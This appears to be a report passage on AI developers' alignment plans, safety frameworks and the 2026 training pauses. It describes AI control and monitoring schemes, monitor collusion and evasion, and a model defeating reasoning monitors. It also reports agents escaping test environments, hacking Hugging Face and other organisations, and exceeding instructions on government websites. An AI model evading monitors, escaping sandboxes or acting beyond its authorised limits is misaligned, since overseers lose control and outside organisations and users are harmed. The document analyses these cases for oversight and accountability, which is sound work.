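Shah and colleagues expect developers to keep building AI roughly as they do now, by training large models on data with increasing computing power. They see nothing in that method that would stop progress at human level, and they think it plausible that someone will build powerful AI by 2030. Because time may be short, they want safety measures that a developer could add to its existing training process at short notice. They put less weight on methods that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready, although they think such research is worth funding.

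They also assume that general capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps while computing power and research effort rise gradually. If that is right, a developer can test its safety methods on each model and find their flaws before the next one arrives. But the assumption can hold even when progress is fast. If AI systems that do research compressed ten small steps in capability from ten years at today's pace into one year, each step would be as small as before, but the developer would have about five weeks to learn from each model instead of a year. Finding the cause of a failure and changing the training could easily take longer than that.

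For this case, Shah and colleagues suggest that AI might take over more of the safety work. Like OpenAI, they think developers should automate alignment research when they can, but they treat automation as a way to speed the research up "rather than as the primary aim". If progress is gradual in calendar time too, this is an advantage over OpenAI's 2023 plan, because Google DeepMind could still make headway if AI turned out to be a poor alignment researcher. If there are only five weeks between models, people could not keep up alone, and Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, would have to decide how far to trust an AI system's research.

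### Two lines of defence

Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, such as confidently giving an answer that it knows is wrong but that will pass a reviewer's checks. If an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, Shah and colleagues call that a mistake. They leave mistakes out of the paper because they expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual release, to handle most of them.

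The first line of defence is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. This starts with amplified oversight, Google DeepMind's name for scalable oversight. Ideally, the model's answers would be judged as well as a person could judge them if she understood every reason behind them and had unlimited time to think. Developers could get closer to this ideal by having two copies of a model debate each other, which OpenAI's team had also considered. But people may be biased even on simple questions, and the human judge would then reach the wrong answer even if both debaters were honest. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling such biases and correcting for them if they prove to be a problem in practice.

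Good judgements are of limited use if developers collect them on the wrong tasks. A model that learned to behave well while writing emails and code may behave badly when someone lets it move money. Google DeepMind's answer, which it calls robust training, is to search for situations where the model is likely to fail and add them to the training. If the model could also estimate its own uncertainty, developers could send the most uncertain cases to human judges first.

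The second line of defence, often called AI control, is meant to limit the damage if the training fails. Google DeepMind borrows from computer security and treats the model like an employee who may be working against the company. It gives the model only the access that a task needs, keeps it in a closed environment, logs its actions and monitors them. A system that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one.

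This arrangement can catch only the harmful actions that the cheap monitor flags. Suppose a model takes a million actions, 20 of them harmful, and the cheap monitor flags 10,000, including 18 of the harmful ones. The expensive monitor has to read only 1% of the actions, but even if it is perfect, two harmful actions get through. A monitor that is itself an AI system might also be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees, a danger that Shah and colleagues call collusion.

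Developers can measure the second line of defence by training or instructing a model to try to do harm in a test and counting how often it succeeds. Unlike an honesty test, this doesn't require knowing an ordinary model's goals, but it does require the testers to attack as cleverly as a real misaligned model would.

#### Arguing that a model is safe

Shah and colleagues describe four ways to make a safety case about misalignment. A developer can argue that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, that the developer would notice and stop an attempt, that training gave the model no reason to pursue the wrong goals, or that researchers understand its workings well enough to certify it. They considered the last argument a long way off. They thought the first suited the models of early 2025, but warned that it might not apply for much longer.

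Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. By October 2026 this argument had become harder to make. Google could not rule out that its newest model, without safeguards, was approaching the level at which it might evade or undermine human oversight, according to the company's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google therefore has to rely more on its safeguards and on evidence about how the model tends to behave, which are harder to establish than a lack of ability.

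### What the paper leaves open

Shah and colleagues call their paper a research agenda, and its extended summary gives no budget, number of staff or deadline for any of the methods. For example, they write that interpretability still needs significant investment in basic science but do not say how much Google DeepMind will spend on it. An outsider can check whether the company has worked on both lines of defence but has no standard for judging how much work would be enough.

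There is more public evidence about Google DeepMind's second line of defence. In June 2026 the company published a road map for guarding against its own AI agents, listing about 15 possible safeguards. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), its monitoring system had analysed roughly a million coding tasks, and the company used what it learned to build a live monitor for an agent called Gemini Spark. One proposed safeguard is to have a less capable but trusted model read another model's reasoning, which reduces the risk of collusion.

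Google DeepMind reported that most of the flagged events came from agents misunderstanding a request or trying too hard to please the user. Under the paper's definitions, many of these would probably count as mistakes, a category the paper had set aside. The monitor is useful for catching them, but a million mostly well-meant tasks provide little evidence of how it would perform against a model trying to avoid it.

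The April 2025 paper also suggested that developers might want to avoid using monitors as a training signal, for the same reason that OpenAI wants to keep graders away from a model's reasoning. By October 2026, Google described this as its practice, saying that it uses the monitors' findings to fix weaknesses in its training environments but avoids training models directly against the monitors. It also urged other companies to keep their models' reasoning readable.

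By Google's own account, it has therefore kept its promise to pursue a second line of defence. Outsiders cannot check the first line from public evidence, including how much amplified oversight contributes to training Gemini. thezvi judged the training methods in the October report to be standard, and complained that the company kept its description of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets.

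Google DeepMind also changed course on interpretability, about a year before Anthropic's team did, and moved to more practical work. This fits the paper's judgement that interpretability had not yet enabled its intended uses, such as exposing a misaligned model that passes every test. The paper set no target for interpretability, so the company did not miss one by changing direction.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes less automation of AI research than Anthropic's or OpenAI's figures do. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the process with people still involved. If that is right, Google had not yet reached the fast scenario in which its approach would need AI to do much of the safety work.

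### How the safety framework treats misalignment

Google DeepMind applies its approach to misuse through its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has gradually extended to cover misalignment. The first version, from May 2024, mainly covered people misusing models. The second, announced in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), added the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control.

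Version 3.0, from September 2025, covered models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down, as Google DeepMind (2025) explained at the time. In that version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company described two levels of what it called instrumental reasoning:

- At Level 1, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control.
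- At Level 2, the company cannot rule this out even when it monitors the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

The suggested safeguard for Level 1 was an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. For Level 2 the company listed only future work. It called the whole section "illustrative only" and set no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets firmer rules for the lower level, an improvement on the earlier section, which committed the company to nothing. Level 1 became the Stealth and Situational Awareness level and kept nearly the same definition. When a model reaches it, the company must periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including the risk from high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research. If it judges the risk from internal use unacceptable,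 it must add safeguards.

But the same revision removed Level 2. Google DeepMind merged misalignment with AI research ability, so the higher levels now depend on whether AI has substantially accelerated AI progress or can do the work of any of Google's research teams. A model that can hide its intentions from every monitor but is mediocre at research would have reached the higher level under the September 2025 text. It now stays at the lower level, alongside models that a simple monitor would catch, and Google does not require a full safety case there.

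The higher misalignment level counts as redefined because hiding and speeding up research are different abilities, and the company had no safeguard for the case where monitoring fails. There is still a reasonable argument for the change. A model good enough at hiding to reach Level 2 might also hide that ability during tests, whereas a company can measure how much faster its own research is going. Severe harm may also be more likely once AI does much of the research.

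thezvi reads the October report as showing that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has an incentive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. This drop in performance gives some protection, since the most dangerous plans would probably be hard, but it may shrink as models get better at reasoning without writing it down.

In April 2026 the company also replaced its September 2025 promise to update the framework at least once a year with a promise to review it at least once a year. It had already published an update within seven months, so it kept the original promise for the first year. The ongoing promise counts as redefined because a review can end without any changes.

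*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new lower levels and tighter security. But it notes how much still depends on the company's own judgement and calls the new governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph and does not name the committee that decides whether a risk is acceptable. thezvi thought all three leading companies had made reasonable practical decisions so far, but that their increasingly general assessments would fail if the people in charge stopped taking safety seriously.

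### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, the month after he left. The company's only stated goal is to build a superintelligence that is safe and acts in people's interests. The other founders were Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, who has since left for Meta, according to a fact box in Globes' Hebrew article *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*.

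On 27 July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced an investment in SSI and a long-term partnership, but neither company disclosed the sum. Citing The Information, The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* put it at several billion dollars, on top of more than $3 billion from earlier investors. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* estimated Nvidia's share at about $5 billion and the total at $7 billion. The two reports' figures don't quite match, so they are rough. The deal should increase SSI's computing power tenfold within a year. SSI had just over 50 employees in August.

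It has published very little about what it will do with these resources. According to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026), the company had no product and gave no public demonstration in its first two years. Sutskever has argued that AI has moved from an age of scaling, when more data and chips were enough, to an age of research that needs new ideas. When he announced the Nvidia deal, he said the company's work focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. This gives a research direction but no method anyone could test, and it concerns making AI more capable at least as much as making it safe.

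Nvidia got what its announcement called rare access to the research before investing. That is the closest thing to an outside check, but Nvidia was deciding whether to invest in a future customer, not whether that company's systems would be safe.

Secrecy can keep new ways of making AI more capable from less careful developers. Without a product, Sutskever's company should also avoid the competition for chips between customers and researchers that Leike complained about at OpenAI. But Globes reported in late August that investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said the company's first language model would appear within about a week.

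Experts quoted in the same coverage speculated that the model could keep learning after its release by updating its own parameters as it reads, and some doubted that the company had made it safer. According to Globes, earlier attempts at continual learning had led models to lose information or their safety training. If the speculation is right, the company would need to explain how tests done before release still apply to a model that has since changed. Safe Superintelligence has not published an alignment plan in the sense used here, because it has named a goal but no method, date or share of its resources that outsiders could check.

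### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Chinese developers

Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all published safety frameworks, which METR compared in December 2025. None of the nine elements in that comparison concerns the staff, money or computing power that a company will devote to alignment.

Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta says it will stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. That condition is clear, but applying it means judging whether the model would make possible an attack that otherwise could not happen. METR's list of the risks Meta covers does not include a model acting against its developers, so the framework contains no plan for alignment.

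Microsoft comes a little closer, because it tracks advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI research, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It rates each capability as low, medium, high or critical, using descriptions instead of numerical cut-offs. Microsoft argues that this keeps the scheme flexible while the science is still developing, but the descriptions also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model rated "medium" should have been "high". The framework sets conditions for stopping both development and release.

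Of the three, only xAI names loss of control as a risk. It also outlines numerical thresholds, which should be easier to check, but says only that it "may utilize" them. METR found no conditions for halting development and no evaluation schedule in xAI's policy, while Meta's and Microsoft's policies include both. These provisions describe when a company will be careful with a model, but they don't explain how xAI expects to make a model pursue the right goals.

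Google, Meta, xAI and three other companies pledged in September 2026 to strengthen their internal controls, monitoring and detection. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* describes the pledge as voluntary.

METR counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks, out of twenty that had promised to at or after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. None of the twelve is Chinese, so leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing. The list covers only safety frameworks, so it doesn't show whether Chinese companies have published alignment research or other plans.

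The table sets these documents beside the earlier plans. For Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developers it follows METR's comparison of December 2025.

| Developer and document | Method | Stated resources | Dates | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, superalignment plan (2023) | Build an automated alignment researcher and use it to align superintelligence | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | Four years | The published research, but not the compute |
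| Anthropic, *Core views* (2023) and roadmap (2026) | Several research programmes; later, goals for security, safeguards and policy | None among the roadmap's goals | Dates for most roadmap goals; none now for alignment | Public documents; the rest relies on Anthropic's reports |
| Google DeepMind, *An Approach* (2025) | Train models to be aligned, and contain them if that fails | None in its summary | None in its summary | Whether it publishes work on each method |
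| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (2026) | Assess and reduce risk when a model reaches a set level | None | Review at least once a year | Changes to the text and published safety reports |
| Safe Superintelligence | Almost nothing published | Billions raised; no stated share for safety | None | Nothing specific to alignment |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Limits on misuse; no route to alignment | Not compared | Sets times for evaluations | Whether it stops at its critical threshold, if it publishes its assessments |
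| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Rates capabilities, including autonomy | Not compared | Sets times for evaluations | The descriptions of each level, but not how Microsoft applies them |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Numerical thresholds for misuse and loss of control | Not compared | No evaluation schedule | Scores against the thresholds, where xAI publishes them |
| Chinese developers | No framework on METR's list | – | – | – |

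## Did developers stop when their own safety conditions were not met?

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted or delayed some of their most advanced work in 2026, after AI agents they were testing broke into other organisations' computers. Their published stopping rules required almost none of these pauses. The rules mostly apply when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, whereas most of the pauses came after models had taken unauthorised actions.

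### What the companies had promised

The earliest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI feared that a late race to AGI would leave no time for safety. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and has the right values, so outsiders cannot tell from public evidence when the promise should apply or whether OpenAI has kept it.

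Anthropic's pledge depended on its own safeguards rather than a rival's progress. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each level. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not provide the protections a level required. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei hoped this would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually lead to binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies.

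The highest level in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "Critical". A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards for such a model.

### How Anthropic's pledge changed

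Anthropic first changed a smaller commitment. In 2023 it had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know the next level's requirements before it needed them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4 in the way Anthropic had promised.

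An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 text was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, which had turned the levels into sets of protections that Anthropic did not have to define in advance. The company later added that its policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The policy still lacked the "warning sign evaluations" included in the original promise, which were tests meant to show that a model was getting close to those thresholds. The commitment counts as redefined because Anthropic changed it before it fell due. Few readers would have noticed the change, because the main version history did not mention it. Only a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from that page, discussed it.

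Karnofsky (2024) makes a serious case for letting companies revise such promises. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* argues that a mature understanding of AI risk could take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments now, just as they release early versions of products, and improve them as they notice problems. On this view, critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it answers its own open questions, rather than complain about a lack of rigour.

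That is a good defence of replacing a test that doesn't work, but a weaker defence of changing whether the company will stop at all. A pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to conclude that the pledge needs improving.

Anthropic made that larger change in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes it as rolling back the commitment to pause. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without them, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

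The 2023 pledge counts as redefined because a narrower version of it survives. That version may seldom apply, since Amodei himself said in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and it made the pledge partly to influence them. The main problem with the company's argument is that rivals have less reason to follow a pledge that lapses if they don't. GovAI raised a version of this concern. In 2025, Obsolete questioned what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. That objection applies less to version 3.0, which Anthropic announced openly and explained.

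### The incidents and pauses of the summer

Five months later, in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, Fortune (2026) reported. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then reviewed the rest of the work case by case.

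According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April. Google and Meta also reported that models took unplanned or prohibited actions during testing. None of these cases had yet had significant consequences, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

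On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed Astra's release. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of what it could do in cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the wider response on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. A significant number of Astra workloads also remained paused until OpenAI could move them into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment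 research. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

#### Did the Critical rule require OpenAI to stop?

Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the rule took effect. Forkast treats 7 August as the date OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. If that is right, the 2025 wording required the company to halt the model's development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements, so on this reading it partly kept the promise.

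In August, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By the time it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, it had written stronger safeguards, and it began releasing the model two days later. On this reading, the duty to halt never arose and OpenAI kept its promise. Both readings rely on OpenAI's account. Under the second, the rule never requires a developer to stop if it writes its safeguards before it finishes classifying the model.

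The attack on Hugging Face raised a different problem. The framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, and a model can misbehave badly without passing any of them. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed a broader approach. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, Altman explained the pause by saying that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. He expected the whole field to need shared standards, but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". This condition is more general than the framework's thresholds, but outsiders cannot check whether it has been met because it depends on what executives feel, though in this case they did act.

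#### Anthropic's quieter pause

On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) presented this as a public split between the two companies. On 31 August, Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some work, describing the measures as a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents.

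The two statements can both be true, because the first assumed that the safeguards were working, and the July incidents had shown that some of Anthropic's test environments were not. Still, readers in mid-August would have thought the companies were further apart than they were. Anthropic paused part of its work six months after giving up its unconditional promise to stop, and no published rule appears to have required the pause.

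### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been offline and used a public chatbot service. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that users' images leaked as a result. OpenAI stopped the run at once. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

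The wider pause became public on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Some had posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet, and others had come across developer keys for Department of Education data. Both agencies said they had found no harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

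OpenAI's report gives the escape of 20 September as the reason, although the timing makes the government incidents look like the cause. The company explained that its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption had turned out to be false, so the safety case no longer showed that the run was safe.

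Of the 2026 pauses, this one comes closest to a developer stopping because its own stated condition had failed. But the condition came from a document OpenAI had written for itself, and OpenAI did not publish its proposal to require such documentation from all developers until eight days after the escape.

#### How it ended

OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems to look for others. It did not intend to resume training the model that had escaped. For the tests, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training and internal use on 1 October.

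OpenAI described the restart as coming 11 days after the pause began, a figure that counts from the day of the escape. The wider pause lasted about six days if it began when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, and according to Infocom, TechCrunch was still asking at the end of November whether the pause continued.

OpenAI said it had met its condition for resuming. It had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though a more difficult route might exist. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said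 it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this. The monitoring weakness is relevant to the second assumption in OpenAI's safety case because an agent that exploited it might have reached the internet without setting off an alarm.

#### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer withholding a product because of how a model behaved rather than how capable it was. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for staying within authorised limits, so the decision went beyond what the company had promised. Shelving a release protects only the public, because the company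 can still use the model internally, where most of the year's incidents began.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

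Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and limited internal use of one while testing continued. But it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The Russian magazine Profile, citing Amodei's footnotes, reports that smaller training projects continue and that he expects them to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

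It is too early to judge the delay. Anthropic has not said what result would satisfy it, so if it starts on time in January, outsiders will not know whether that is because the model's security and alignment met a standard or only because the six weeks had passed.

#### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei also described an experiment in which Anthropic, after training a model that advances its capabilities, will wait 14 days before using it to help develop a more powerful successor, so that researchers have time to examine the new model. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that he wants the law to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

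The rule is easy to state and applies at a sensible time. If a model has a hidden tendency to weaken the tests researchers ask it to write, and it starts work on its successor the day after training, it could affect that successor before anyone notices. Examining the model for two weeks first gives researchers at least a chance to find the problem.

A two-week wait may be too short. Anthropic's break-ins dated back to April and the company disclosed them at the end of July, and OpenAI was still reviewing its summer incidents in late September. Those delays include time spent investigating and informing people, so they overstate how long detection took. But some failures appear only after a model has done a lot of work, and a longer wait helps only if people use the model heavily during it. Anthropic gave no date for the experiment. Outsiders could check it if the company published when each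 model finished training and when it first worked on a successor.

The table sets out what each company stopped and why.

| When in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use internet tools | Lifted case by case; some work still paused on 18 August | No known rule |
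| August, OpenAI | The same attack, and evidence that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models; the largest planned run; many Astra workloads | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | For Astra, depending on when the Critical rule took effect |
| Summer, Anthropic | Break-ins during evaluations | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | No known rule |
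| September, OpenAI | An agent reached the live internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days by OpenAI's count | No, although an assumption in its own safety case had failed |
| September, OpenAI | Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned public release | Shelved | No known rule |
| November, Anthropic | None, by its own account | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | No known rule |

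### What can one company achieve by stopping?

Amodei had published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, and use the time gained wisely. The idea already had support inside the industry. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI proposed an international organisation in June that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary, a week after Anthropic said that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good if it were possible. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies also signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to SmarterX.

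Both companies would prefer to slow down together, because a pause by one company has a limited effect. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops for six weeks, it still reaches the next level of capability first, six weeks later than it would have. If it stops for six months, the rival gets there three months after the leader would have, and the other three months delay only the company that stopped. Leaving aside copying and other complications, a pause by the leader delays the frontier by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter, and a pause by a company in second place does not delay it at all.

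Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are, in most cases, no more than six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones. By the same reasoning, even if all the American companies stopped together, they could delay progress at the frontier by about that long before Chinese developers caught up.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is much weaker when a pause is meant to stop a company's own models from doing harm than when it is meant to slow the whole field. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which could remove that danger by stopping them, whatever its rivals were doing. A company with an insecure test environment therefore has good reason to stop and repair it, even if the company is in second place. Anthropic's conduct in August fits this distinction better than its policy does, because the company paused risky training without first requiring a significant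 lead.

A developer that stops alone can still lose ground to competitors. OpenAI said that it had paused without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Much earlier, Anthropic held back the first Claude because Amodei feared starting a race, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway. TIME estimated that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

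#### Do competitors follow a good example?

Amodei's broader answer is the "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. He tells new hires to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates have mentioned it.

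thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this mechanism appealing but has doubts about relying on it. Candidates who want to seem a good fit may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. More importantly, a company at the frontier also pushes others to race towards superintelligence. thezvi thinks Anthropic's own standards are woefully inadequate, so he considers the two races together a bad bargain, and he points out that a company can set a good example from second place. His deeper disagreement concerns the problem itself. Amodei has to believe that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. thezvi agrees that safeguards deal with most problems in today's systems, but doesn't expect that to be enough for much stronger ones.

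How much six weeks can achieve depends partly on who is right in this disagreement. If the remaining problems are mostly weak passwords, leaky environments and too few staff, a short delay can help a lot. Amodei said that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving over a hundred more. But if the field lacks a method that would work on a superintelligence, six weeks is very little time to find one.

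Faster progress also reduces the effect of the delay. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks of a year and still make almost 1.8 times the previous year's progress, because the remaining 46 weeks would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier rate. Anthropic has delayed only one stage of one model, so the real loss is smaller.

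#### Should governments impose the limits?

Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and independent testing, and would have regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This resembles the pause in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which the company no longer promises to carry out alone, except that it would apply to every developer subject to the law. That largely answers Anthropic's objection about domestic competitors, but it does nothing about developers abroad unless other governments adopt similar rules.

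Some critics want to go further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, AI safety experts argued that the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In the essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits would be great.

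In September, President Trump rejected even slowing down, telling reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was ahead of China. He had agreed with Xi Jinping, China's president, to share information on AI dangers, which could be a first step towards a joint slowdown. Neither that agreement nor the American position obliges any company to stop.

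For now the companies' own conditions remain the main restraint, and the newest are vaguer than the earlier ones. OpenAI wrote in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", without saying who would decide that it was safe. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Neither promise can be checked from public evidence. Anthropic's 2023 pledge had at least named the protections the company would need before it could continue.

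## Can outsiders tell whether a developer keeps its plan?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, protect model weights from theft and do safety research. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether they followed through. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to find out from public documents.

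### Scoring the White House commitments

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. Two of them separately scored every company on every question and gave a quotation as evidence. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, and left out leaks and press reports.

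OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The average was 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
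| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack models to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. The paper's two figures for protecting model weights differ only because the text lists Palantir among the companies scoring zero, while the tables give it full marks.

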